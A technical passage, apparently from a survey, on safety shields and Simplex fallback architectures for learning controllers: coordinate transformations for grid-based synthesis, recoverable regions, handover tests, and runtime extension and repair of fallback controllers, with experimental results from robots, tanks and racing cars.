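The team applied the idea to three larger models. In the first, a satellite has to avoid several obstacles without drifting too far out, and polar coordinates suit it for the same reason. For the bouncing ball, they replaced height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free fall. The cart-pole model, in which a moving cart balances a pole, had no obvious constant, so they found a transformation by experiment.

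| Model | Cells, original grid | Cells, transformed grid | Time, original | Time, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The time saved for the ball may be overstated, because the 19 minutes reported in the 2023 experiments was for a grid of 3.6 million cells, and a grid of 900,000 took just over two minutes. Even so, 650 cells is less than a thousandth of the smaller grid.

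The choice of coordinates also matters. Describing the ball by energy and height, rather than energy and velocity, left every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so each cell mixes two very different situations.

For the cart-pole, stopping the loop early helped the team find better coordinates. On a 20-by-20 grid in the original coordinates, the loop proved no cell safe. The team then ran it for only three rounds, which gave a set guaranteed safe for only three steps. They fitted a cubic curve to the shape of that set and used the curve to straighten the coordinates. On a new grid of the same size, the loop ran to the end and produced a usable shield. The team used the three-round set only to choose the coordinates, so its lack of a lasting guarantee did no harm.

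It is harder to say how much larger the safe regions became, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes so that the plotted shields looked alike. They also note that neither shield of a pair is strictly more permissive than the other. The clearest gain is around the satellite's central obstacle. The original grid marked a large area around the obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead there was known to be safe. The transformed grid fitted the obstacle tightly.

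A satellite agent trained without a shield scored 1.123 (higher is better). The score fell to 0.786 with the shield from the original grid and rose to 1.499 with the transformed shield. The transformed shield also gave the best result for the ball and the cart-pole. These are single averages with no reported spread, but they suggest that the blocking rule can restrict the agent more because of the shape of the cells than because of the safety rule itself.

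Uppaal Coshy reduces the memory needed to store a shield on a fine grid. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger rectangles and stores the result as a decision tree. The merged shield behaves exactly like the original. For the bouncing ball, synthesis on 1.43 million cells took 218 seconds, and merging them into 2,972 regions took another 53 seconds. Synthesis for a converter that steps up voltage took much longer, 1,430 seconds for 136,800 cells, because the converter's random behaviour required 20 simulations from each sample point. Merging reduced those cells to 571 regions.

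Brorholt and colleagues also tried the energy transformation in the new tool. It needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging the cells left 79 regions. Merging reduces the storage a fine grid needs but not the computation, so choosing good coordinates is still worthwhile.

Uppaal Coshy also lets the designer leave variables out of the grid, and it sets each omitted variable to its value in the initial state. If that variable affects safety, the tool may classify a cell as safe even though it is unsafe at other values of the variable. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a car one metre from a wall is safe if parked but unsafe at high speed. A grid that recorded only position and assumed a speed of zero would label the car safe in both cases.

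### When the start state is blocked

A coarse grid usually takes away some of the agent's freedom, but it can also leave the designer without a usable shield. If the start state isn't in a proven winning cell, the blocking rule can't guarantee safety from there. This happened repeatedly in the 2023 experiments of Brorholt and colleagues. Apart from the ball, the models were a car following another without crashing, a pump keeping the oil in a tank between two limits, and a voltage converter that has to stay within half a volt of its target.

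| Model | Cells when the start was not proven safe | Cells when it was | Time for the successful grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 min |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 1.1 million | 32 min to 5 h 23 min |
| Voltage converter | 310,000 | 1.7 million | 4 to 18 min |
| Bouncing ball, with JuliaReach | 900,000 | 3.6 million | 41 h |

The ranges of times come from different numbers of sample points. For the converter, the grid of 310,000 cells produced a shield in 41 seconds with two points per dimension, but with three or four points the start state no longer counted as safe. The additional samples revealed transitions that had been missed, so the first shield existed only because too few samples had left its model incomplete. The team's statistical test found no unsafe run under that shield either, so such a test may reveal little about a missing transition.

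Failure to prove a start state safe can have causes other than cell size. On the 3.6-million-cell grid for the ball, JuliaReach at first also failed to prove the start state safe. It divides each control period into small time steps, and halving the step from 0.002 to 0.001 was enough to obtain a shield on the same grid. Shrinking the cells instead would have multiplied the work without addressing the cause. The treatment of states outside the grid is another possible cause.

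The exact start state is worth checking before recomputing anything. If it has an action that leads only to states in Y, it is winning, whatever the verdict on its cell. An agent that starts at 6 on the four-cell track can go back to 4, and from then on the original proof applies. A table with one entry per cell would not show this, because going back from 8, which is in the same cell, leads to 9.

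### Telling a lost game from a coarse grid

A blocked start state can also mean that the specification is *unrealizable*, meaning that no controller can guarantee it against every behaviour of the environment. Finer cells would not help in that case, and the designer has to change the rule, the system or the assumptions about the environment.

The cautious pass cannot distinguish the two cases, but the generous pass sometimes can. If the generous pass drops the cell containing the start state, the game cannot be won from that state at any grid resolution. If it keeps the cell, the question is still open. A designer whose tool runs only the cautious pass should therefore add the generous one before trying a much finer grid.

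For continuous systems, sampling cannot simply replace an exact calculation. The generous pass can drop a cell only after proving that no state in it has a safe action. Finding no safe action at a few sampled points doesn't prove this, because a winning state may lie between them.

Even a correct verdict of "losing" gives the designer little idea of what to change. Brorholt and colleagues write that explaining why a state is marked unsafe would help in debugging a model, but Uppaal Coshy does not yet provide such explanations. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that produces them for specifications written in a temporal logic with numbers. The method searches for a short plan by which the environment forces a violation, instead of dividing the states into cells.

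In one example, the environment picks a whole number x in each round and the agent picks a whole number y. If x is below 2, the agent's next y must be greater than 1. If x is at least 2, the agent's current y must be less than x. If the environment plays 1 and then 2, the agent needs a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2 in the second round, and there is none. Those two moves are enough to explain why the agent can't satisfy the rules, whatever it does.

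The method writes out the specification for k rounds and uses a solver to check whether the environment has a winning plan of that length. It starts with k = 1 and increases k until it finds a plan or reaches a limit. An *unconditional* plan fixes all the environment's moves in advance, as in the example. A *conditional* plan lets the environment respond to what the agent has done so far. Finding either kind of plan proves that the specification is unrealizable. If a safety specification is unrealizable, a conditional plan of some finite length exists, though an unconditional one may not.

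A plan can also reveal the faulty assumption. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a drone that has to avoid obstacles in turbulent wind. In one plan, wind too strong for the drone to counter pushes it into an obstacle. In another, the wind pushes the drone one way, eases until the drone recovers, then pushes it harder the other way. The second plan shows that the specification lets the wind reverse from one moment to the next, which real wind may not do. The designer can rule out such reversals and try again. Refining the cells would not have helped, because the error was in the description of the environment.

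The search takes much longer when the environment is allowed to respond. On industrial benchmarks, the faster version of the method searched for unconditional plans of up to 100 rounds in 8 to 14 seconds, plus a few seconds of preparation. Conditional plans of up to 10 rounds took between 6 and 90 minutes, and at 20 rounds half of the runs gave no result. For a controller that acts every tenth of a second, 20 rounds cover two seconds, and a heavy vehicle's crash may become unavoidable more than two seconds before it happens. The method also works only for specifications for which synthesis is decidable, and logics that carry richer data from one round to the next remain future work. This limits its use for physical models in which each position depends on the last.

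If the search reaches its limit without finding a plan, the result is "uncertain", and the start state may be winning or may lose only in a longer game. This kind of search complements refinement. On the track, for example, positions 6 and 8 share an undetermined cell. A search from 8 finds a forced violation in one round. A search from 6 would never find one, but splitting the cell once proves that 6 is winning. A designer with a blocked start state can therefore run both methods at once, since refinement can confirm that the start is winning and the search can confirm that it is lost.

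## Handing control to a verified fallback controller

The blocking rule keeps the agent away from positions 6 and 7 on the track because the calculation on cells can't prove that they are winning. Sometimes another proof is available. Many machines already have a simple controller that brakes, hovers or steers back to a resting point, and engineers may have verified that it keeps the machine safe when it starts in any of a known set of states. If that set includes some undetermined states, the shield can let the agent enter them and hand control to this *fallback controller* when the agent proposes a dangerous action.

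### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers used this arrangement long before anyone built shields for learning agents. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented the *Simplex architecture* as a way to upgrade a factory's software while the factory runs. Companies were keeping outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. Running the software on several computers and following the majority didn't help, because the other computers would outvote an upgrade installed on a minority, however good it was, and a faulty upgrade installed on a majority would make the system fail. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied Simplex to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors.

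The architecture has three parts. The *advanced controller* performs well but is unverified. The *baseline controller*, which is the fallback, is simple enough to verify. A *decision module* chooses which of them controls the machine. For a shielded learner, the agent is the advanced controller and the shield is the decision module. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

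Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Engineers who have verified a slow program but not a faster, more complicated one can still use the fast one if it can only rearrange the items, a simple check confirms that its output is in order, and a timer limits how long it may run. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. Control commands are harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether one is correct. But a machine can safely execute a doubtful command if the fallback controller could still stabilise the machine from the resulting state. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within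 the limits in which the secondary one can fly it stably.

### Two conditions on the recoverable region

The *recoverable region*, R, is the set of states from which engineers have verified the fallback. It has to meet two conditions:

1. R contains no unsafe state.
2. If the fallback takes over anywhere in R, the system stays in R, whatever the environment does.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states this way. The first condition alone isn't enough, because position 8 on the track is safe, but a fallback that always goes back would move from there to 9. In the original Simplex, the designer computes R before deployment and it stays fixed. Some later designs enlarge R during operation by computing reachable states in real time.

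For some systems a formula describes the region. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, use one from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated cars. The fallback for a car following another is to brake at a comfortable rate. It avoids a collision if the gap is larger than

v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

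or larger than zero if this expression is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration, b is its comfortable braking rate and B is the front car's emergency braking rate. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, on the assumption that it is still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with a response time of 1 second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s², the required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

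Another common choice is an ellipsoid. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines R as the set of states x for which xᵀPx < 1, where x measures how far the system is from its target and P is a matrix that depends on the fallback. The value of xᵀPx never rises while the fallback is in control, so a system that starts inside the ellipsoid stays inside. The designer must also make the ellipsoid small enough to exclude every unsafe state. Checking whether a state is in R takes only a few multiplications.

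If the fallback has memory, the region R must include its internal state. Suppose a fallback on the track repeats the cycle back, back, forward. If it takes over at position 5 at the start of the cycle, it moves to 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0, and stays safe afterwards. But if its counter has reached the forward step, it moves from 5 to 8 and loses. Whether position 5 is recoverable therefore depends on the counter, so R has to consist of pairs of a position and a counter value. Resetting the counter at every handover simplifies the test, because the shield then only needs the positions that are recoverable from the start of the cycle. Controllers that add up past errors also have memory, so their running total must likewise be included in R or reset at handover.

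The fallback's internal state is easy to overlook because Sha and colleagues left the controllers' internal states out of their 1995 safety constraints. They did this so that engineers could combine controllers built in different ways. This works for the advanced controller because the proof assumes nothing about it, but the proof does depend on how the fallback behaves.

### Combining the fallback with the proven winning cells

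A shield can combine the fallback with the verdicts from the cell calculation. As before, let Y be the set of all states in proven winning cells. The agent may go anywhere in Y or R, provided that the shield defends each set with that set's own strategy.

When the agent proposes an action, the shield applies the *handover test*, which passes the action only if every possible next state lies in Y ∪ R. If the action fails in a state in Y, the shield substitutes an action whose possible next states all lie in Y. The proof for the blocking rule showed that such an action always exists. If the action fails in a state in R but not in Y, the shield substitutes the fallback's action, which keeps the system in R. In all three cases the next state lies in Y ∪ R, so a run that starts there stays there, always has an available action, and never reaches an unsafe state.

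The separate strategies matter because the fallback may fail in a part of Y that lies outside R, and the cell calculation provides no safe action for a state outside Y. The shield must also identify the state more precisely than by its cell, because positions 6 and 8 share a cell but only 6 can be recoverable. If a sensor on the track may be off by one, the test must allow for the possibility that an agent that seems to be at 3 is at 4.

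*Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a fleet of laboratory cars that sometimes collided because of poor position estimates. Crenshaw used Simplex to redesign the vision system that located the cars. The new system also reports how uncertain a car's location is, and the car stops if the uncertainty is too high.

Suppose the fallback always goes back, and the designer has verified it on positions 0 to 6. From each of these it leads to a position between 0 and 4, so both conditions hold. It would also work from 7, but the designer hasn't proved that. The agent may now enter 6, which adds two pairs, forward from 3 and back from 6, to the 9 that the blocking rule allows.

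A different fallback could do better by going forward from positions 3 and 4 and back from 5, 6 and 7, which keeps the agent between 3 and 7 forever. It needs no instructions for positions 0 to 2 because those belong to Y. Together, Y and positions 3 to 7 cover the whole winning region.

| Rule | Positions the agent may enter | Pairs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | 0–5 | 9 |
| Fallback that goes back, verified on 0–6 | 0–6 | 11 |
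| Fallback that stays within 3–7 | 0–7 | 13 |
| Exact shield | 0–7 | 13 |

The fallback adds only the recoverable states outside Y. If there are none, the handover test is the same as the blocking rule. The added states lie in undetermined cells, because a recoverable state is always winning and so can't belong to a proven losing cell. The designer can therefore check whether R overlaps a proven losing cell. If it does, one of the calculations contains an error or the two use different models.

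A fallback verified on the same cells with the same transitions adds no states to Y. Suppose the fallback's region R is made up of whole cells. From every state in R, the fallback's action is certain to lead back into R. Y is the largest set of safe cells in which every state has such an action, so it already contains R. The only exception is when the cell calculation requires a single action for each whole cell, since it may then miss a region that a fallback can keep the system inside by acting differently in different parts of a cell. The fallback on the track helps because its region, 0 to 6, cuts through the cell 6–8. In practice, for a fallback to help, its proof needs something that the cell calculation lacks, such as an ellipsoid, a finer grid or a more accurate calculation of where one particular controller leads.

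### Testing before the agent moves

A shield can let the agent act freely in proven winning cells and call the fallback once the agent enters an undetermined one, but this is safe only if every state in which the agent can arrive is recoverable. On the track it is unsafe. An agent at 5 goes forward to 8, the shield detects that cell 6–8 is undetermined and calls the fallback, and the fallback goes back to 9. The designer verified the fallback only on 0 to 6, so the proof doesn't cover a handover at 8.

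The shield can avoid this mistake by predicting the possible results of each proposed action. Another method, which *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes as common, is to shrink R by the greatest distance the system can move in one time step. The fallback then takes over whenever the current state is outside the smaller region. On the track, the longest move is three positions, so the agent chooses freely at 0 to 3 and the fallback acts at 4, 5 and 6. This permits the same moves as the handover test, because back is the only move that passes the test at those three positions. If the agent could also stay in place, this method would prevent it from doing so at 4, 5 and 6, even though staying there is safe.

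The margin has to cover everything that can happen before the fallback takes effect. The braking formula does this by assuming that the rear car is still accelerating during the response time.

### Switching back and forth

The union proof lets the shield return control to the agent as early as the next step, once the agent proposes an action that passes the test. This is safe but can lead to constant switching. For example, with the fallback that goes back, an agent on the track that always proposes forward would repeat the cycle 4, 2, 5, 3, 6. In each cycle, the fallback makes three of the five moves and control switches four times. On a physical machine, rapid switching can wear out the actuators, and alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable by itself.

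Designers therefore add a condition for handing control back. Eberhart and colleagues wait until the safety condition holds with some margin. Other designs keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, called the *dwell time*, or until the system reaches a smaller region well inside R. If the fallback on the track kept control until position 0, the cycle would become 0, 3, 6, 4, 2. The fallback would still make three of the five moves, but control would switch only twice. The safety proof doesn't depend on this condition, so designers can tune it for smooth operation as long as they keep the handover test.

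The shield can also request another action from the agent before it calls the fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) does this for automated cars. Its safety layer sends the learned driving software a list of the constraints its action violates, checks the revised action, and overrides it only if that fails too. The earlier design it builds on could override only with a full stop.

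Their proof shows that the original action, the revised action and the fallback's action each satisfy the safety constraints if the system executes them. For this guarantee to last, the constraints must include the handover test. The proof assumes that the fallback's action keeps the car in a set of states where a safe action is still available, but it doesn't separately assume this about the other two actions. If the constraints only ruled out an immediate collision, they would allow the equivalent of going forward from 5.

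### A delivery robot with one fallback

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* how much a fallback can reduce performance. Their robot delivers parcels along a pavement two metres wide and must stay within one metre of its path. The advanced controller is a reinforcement learner. The fallback steers towards a point one metre ahead on the path and drives at no more than 0.5 metres per second, half the robot's top speed.

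The team estimated the recoverable region by simulating the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. Within the region they chose, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They shrank the region by 0.05 metres, the furthest the robot can travel in one control period, and had the fallback take over outside the smaller region. This margin doesn't account for how far the robot can turn in one period, although its heading also affects how far it will stray.

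They then tested each controller 30 times in a more detailed simulator. One of the tracks had sharp corners, and it produced these results:

| Controller | Greatest distance from path | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained learner | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
| Fully trained learner with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |
| Learner with training cut short | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Learner with training cut short, with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
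| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |

The fallback kept both learners within the one-metre limit. But the fully trained learner with the fallback was hardly faster than the fallback alone, and it strayed further from the path. A standard controller called Regulated Pure Pursuit averaged 0.949 metres per second and stayed within 0.734 metres of the path. On a gently curving track, the learner rarely needed the fallback and kept almost all its speed.

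Part of the loss comes from the rule for handing control back. The team set the dwell time to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations. At the fallback's speed, the robot covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections between corners were 7.5 or 10 metres long. One intervention at a corner could therefore leave the fallback in control for most of the next straight section.

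The 0.936 metres is well above the 0.681 metres that the simulations had suggested as the maximum, because the sharp corners created situations that the random paths hadn't covered. This is also a reason for caution about the region itself, since the safety limit only happened to leave enough room.

### Choosing among several fallbacks

The union proof works for any number of fallbacks. The shield passes an action if every possible next state lies in Y or in the region of at least one fallback, and it must keep track of which fallback can take over safely in the current state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, built a shield of this kind for another delivery robot with the same one-metre limit. Their design doesn't use proven winning cells, so the agent relies entirely on the fallbacks'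 regions.

Both fallbacks are versions of Regulated Pure Pursuit. Fallback A drives at 1 metre per second and fallback B at 1.5. The team chose them from 24 configurations, each of which took about 100 minutes to verify on a laptop. A has a larger region than B (752 cells compared with 664), but B usually brings the robot back to the path sooner.

This time the team calculated the regions with sets of states instead of individual simulations. They first proved that the fallback stabilises the robot within a small ellipsoid around the path. Then they treated the whole state space as one cell and calculated a set containing every state the robot could pass through from that cell under the fallback. The method adds a cell to the region if this set stays within one metre of the path and enters the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds. Otherwise it splits the cell and tries again, down to a fixed depth.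 Cells that still fail at that depth stay outside the region. Verifying a fallback therefore also leaves some cells undetermined, and the method blocks them.

How well a fallback recovers depends on how the path bends, so the team calculated a region for each range of curvature. At runtime, the shield checks the path ahead and accepts a state only if it lies in the region for every bend the robot may meet during recovery. This doesn't in general guarantee safety if the bend changes partway through, although the paper argues that it does. A fallback may recover from a state on a steady left bend and on a steady right bend, yet fail if the path turns from left to right, because by then the robot may be in a state from which the fallback can't handle the right bend. Taking the union of several fallbacks' regions doesn't create this problem, because the shield chooses which fallback to use.

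If no fallback can certify the agent's next action, the shield hands control to the fallback that most recently certified one. During recovery, the shield may switch to a faster fallback once the robot enters that fallback's region. It never switches to a slower one, so the number of switches is limited. It returns control to the agent when the robot is inside the ellipsoid, or inside a slightly smaller copy of it. The size of that copy had no systematic effect in the tests.

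In simulations that used the same simplified dynamics as the proofs, the team reversed the steering for three seconds to imitate a fault. The robot stayed within one metre of the path in all 1,000 runs of each set-up. Some runs used paths whose curvature changed every one to four metres, which is some evidence that changing bends cause little trouble in practice. When the shield intervened, the robot was on average 0.439 metres from the path with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.406 for A alone and 0.392 for B alone, so a second fallback gave the agent only three to five centimetres more room. Recovery took an average of 2.46 seconds with both, compared with 2.82 for A alone and 2.34 for B alone.

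The physical robot behaved differently. With a one-step test, which had been enough in the simplified simulation, it strayed as much as 11 metres from circular paths. The calculations had left out wheel slip, delays in the motors and limits on acceleration, so the regions were too large for the real machine. The team compensated by predicting further ahead. Summed over three circular tracks, the results were:

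| Prediction | Violations with A | Violations with B | Violations with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (one step) | 10 in 16 interventions | 9 in 20 | 8 in 12 |
| 0.25 s | 13 in 24 | 14 in 18 | 9 in 16 |
| 0.5 s | 0 in 41 | 0 in 45 | 3 in 43 |
| 0.75 s | 0 in 25 | 0 in 21 | 0 in 24 |

At half a second, each fallback was safe alone, but combining them caused violations. The team traced these to switches directly to B during a recovery. In theory such switches are harmless, but each relies on the boundary of another region being correct, and here the boundaries were wrong.

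Predicting further ahead makes the shield intervene earlier, but the shield still needs a correct region. The algorithm tests only the state at the end of the prediction, but the safety proof depends on the state after the next step. A designer who uses a longer prediction should test both states. The more reliable remedy is to include effects such as wheel slip in the verification, which the team names as future work.

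The design was also tested on an urban track with a learner that imitated a human driver and a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 0.41 metres from the path. Excluding the start and end of the track, the fallbacks intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, which is far less disruptive than the earlier design's 12.45-second dwell time. The extra calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period. Three runs are too few to show much about rare failures.

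### A fallback that nobody has verified

Engineers disagree about how much verification a fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that puts a heavy burden of proof on the fallback and the switching logic so that the advanced controller needs none, and another that doesn't assume the fallback is safe or verified. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that runtime checks can replace advance verification. A fallback with neither adds no states to the region the agent is allowed to enter, though it may still be worth calling as a last resort.

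In a finite model, the designer can check a claimed region by applying the fallback for one step from every state in the region and confirming that all possible next states are still in it. This is much like using one extra round of the cautious loop to check a set of cells. For continuous systems, the check has to cover whole sets of states, as in the 2026 study.

A correct proof that the fallback is safe can stop applying if the system changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the system moves, and that the original fallback may then no longer work. The fallback must also run when the shield calls it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. Sha therefore requires proof that the advanced software can't corrupt the fallback and that the fallback always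 runs on time.

A fallback controller can have its own fallback in case one of its assumptions fails. Eberhart and colleagues did this for a car that has to pull over and stop at a chosen place. The first fallback guarantees that the car gets there without a collision, as long as the other vehicles keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a second fallback takes over that only avoids collisions and no longer tries to reach the stopping place.

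## Settling the verdict while the system runs

On the track, the fallback that always goes back would keep an agent at position 7 safe, but the designer had verified it only on positions 0 to 6, so the shield had to keep the agent out of 7. The missing proof is one line long, because the fallback moves from 7 to 5, which is proven winning. A shield with a model of the system can find this proof when the agent proposes to move to 7. A *proof on demand* is a verification query that the shield runs during operation about a state the agent is about to reach.

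Checking states while the system runs can take far less work than checking them all beforehand, because a run visits only a tiny part of the state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, compare the work of checking a path with checking the whole space. If a check needs a point every hundredth of a unit, a path of length one takes about 100 points, while a six-dimensional cube with sides of length one takes a trillion. But nobody knows the path in advance, so the shield has to do the work in the short time before each step.

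### Deadlines and defaults

A proof on demand protects the agent only if it finishes before the system commits to the action. It must cover every state the action could lead to and show that the fallback keeps the system safe forever from each one. If the prover runs out of time, the shield must treat the action as unsafe and already have a safe action ready, because there is no time left to look for one.

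These requirements are enough for soundness. Suppose the shield holds a plan that is proven safe from the current state. In a proven winning cell, the plan is to take the safe action from the cell calculation, and elsewhere it is to follow the fallback. If the proof about the agent's proposed action succeeds in time, the shield passes the action, and the proof supplies the plan for the next state. If the proof fails or runs late, the shield takes the next step of the plan it already holds, and the rest of that plan remains safe from the next state. In both cases the shield again holds a proven plan. Safety therefore doesn't depend on the prover succeeding, and a slow prover only limits which actions the agent can take.

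When an agent on the track proposes a move out of positions 0 to 5, which are proven winning, the shield simulates the fallback from the proposed next position until the simulation reaches a proven winning position or an unsafe one.

| Proposed next position | Fallback moves to | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4, proven winning | admit |
| 7 | 5, proven winning | admit |
| 8 | 9, unsafe | refuse |

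This restores the four pairs that the blocking rule loses, so the shield allows all 13 safe pairs without splitting the cell 6–8.

If the proof about state 7 took too long, an agent in state 4 would have to go back to state 2 and try again later. If the shield instead allowed actions by default until the prover rejected them, an agent in state 5 could already be in state 8 when the rejection arrived.

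A proof that finishes late still holds for its state, so the shield can store it and admit that state next time without a calculation. A failed proof shows only that this particular controller fails in that state, not that the state is losing.

### Extending the recoverable region

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, turned this idea into a complete Simplex design. They verify the fallback before deployment on a small recoverable region R and enlarge R while the system runs, in the places where the advanced controller tries to leave it. Every control cycle begins with the handover test. If the proposed action could lead outside R, the design takes the states it could lead to and runs an extension procedure:

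1. Enlarge this set of states a little in every dimension, so that the proof also covers their neighbours. Call the result S₀.
2. Compute S₁, the set of all states the system can reach from S₀ after one cycle under the fallback, then S₂ from S₁, and so on.
3. If some Sₙ contains an unsafe state, give up.
4. If some Sₙ lies entirely within R and the sets S₀ to Sₙ₋₁, add all these sets to R.
5. If neither has happened after a fixed number of cycles, give up.

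Giving up leaves R as it was, and the fallback acts for that cycle.

The enlarged region is still recoverable because it contains no unsafe state and the fallback never leaves it. The procedure would have stopped if it had found an unsafe state. Under the fallback, each added set leads to the next, and the last leads back into the enlarged region. Some runs return to the old R, while others may circulate among the new sets forever, which is just as safe. Exact calculation is impossible for many physical systems, so the computed sets may be larger than the true ones, but this error can only make the procedure give up more often.

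The procedure checks the system only at the end of each cycle, so it could miss a violation that occurs mid-cycle. To prevent this, Maderbacher and colleagues add to the model a violation state that the system can never leave, which keeps any violation detectable when the cycle ends. The same construction lets them enforce deadlines, such as a rule that a tank must refill within 30 time units of running low. For such rules, the state also includes the time left.

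The indexing in the printed pseudocode leaves the starting states, S₀, out of the sets it adds. According to the text, the method adds these states, and the companion repair algorithm does include them. A shield implemented without S₀ would have to prove the same state safe again at every visit.

### Repairing the fallback

An extension fails if the fallback behaves badly in the new states, even when another controller could keep the system safe there. In that case, Maderbacher and colleagues search for a *patch*, a finite sequence of actions that brings the system from the new states back into R. They suggest trying all sequences up to a set length, restricting the search to sensible patterns, or copying what the advanced controller would do in simulation.

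For each candidate patch, the repair algorithm computes the states the system can reach after each action in the sequence. It accepts the patch if none of these states is unsafe and the sequence ends in R or in states the patch has already covered. It then makes the fallback follow the patch in all the states along the way and adds those states to R.

The repair keeps the earlier proof valid, though changing a verified controller could easily invalidate it. Outside the patch, the fallback acts as before and stays in the old region, R. On the patch, each action leads to another patch state or into R, even if the patch passes through states that were already in R. The system therefore never leaves the enlarged region, and no state loses its verdict.

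Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate both algorithms with a single number x that must stay between −3 and 8. In each cycle x rises by 2 if the system is going up and falls by 1 if it is going down. The fallback switches to down when x is above 0 and below 5, and to up when x is above −5 and at most 0. Otherwise it leaves the direction unchanged. Starting from values between 0 and 1, the fallback keeps x between −1 and 2, so the initial region is the range from −1 to 2. The advanced controller's goal is to keep x as high as possible.

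| Value the advanced controller tries to reach | What the fallback would do there | Remedy | Region afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | switch to down | extension | −1 to 4 |
| 6 | keep going up, past the limit | repair | −1 to 6 |
| 8 | keep going up, past the limit | repair | −1 to 8 |

At x = 4, the fallback moves x down to 3 and then 2, which is in the original region, so the extension succeeds. At x = 6, the fallback would keep increasing x, so the extension fails. The repair finds the patch "down, down", which moves x to 5 and then 4, now part of the region. A similar repair at x = 8 extends the region to the upper safety limit.

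### Two water tanks and a racing car

The team first tested extension alone on two connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay below 0.8 metres. If the level in the second tank fell to 0.12 metres, it had to return to 0.3 metres within 30 time units. With one advanced controller, which kept the inflow constantly high, the number of new proofs soon fell to zero. The fallback still intervened often, because it had to keep closing the valve to prevent an overflow. Proofs on demand remove only the interventions caused by missing proofs, not those the safety rule requires.

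The larger test used a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car had to stay on the track and leave the kerbs within 2 time units of touching them. The fallback steered the car to the centre line, turned it parallel to the road and stopped it. On a desktop computer, verifying an initial region along the middle of the circuit took about 20 minutes. A proof on demand then took less than a second, and a switching test without a proof took about 10 milliseconds.

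The first lap needed many proofs. Later laps needed fewer, and the number settled at around 40 per lap. The number did not reach zero within ten laps because the car never started a lap in exactly the same position as before, though the team expects it to reach zero in the long run.

The team also varied how far the extension procedure enlarges the set of states before it attempts a proof. These runs lasted 15,000 control cycles, or seven and a half laps, and began without an initial region:

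| Enlargement | Successful extensions | Times the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

A larger set settles more states with each successful proof, so the shield needs fewer proofs. But if the fallback fails from even one state in the set, the whole proof fails. On the track, enlarging position 7 by one in each direction gives the set 6, 7 and 8. The fallback fails from 8, so the shield would refuse 7 as well. A designer could have the shield retry with a smaller set after a failure, if there is time for a second proof. Even with the largest setting, the fallback acted in fewer than 2 percent of the cycles.

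Repair took much longer. The team started with a fallback that could only stop the car, and only when the car was within one unit of the centre line and pointing along the road. Each patch turned the car to one heading for a while and then to another. With 12 choices for each heading and 4 for how long to hold the first, there were 576 candidate patches. Simulating ten laps took 4 hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend repairing the fallback in a simulator before deploying it.

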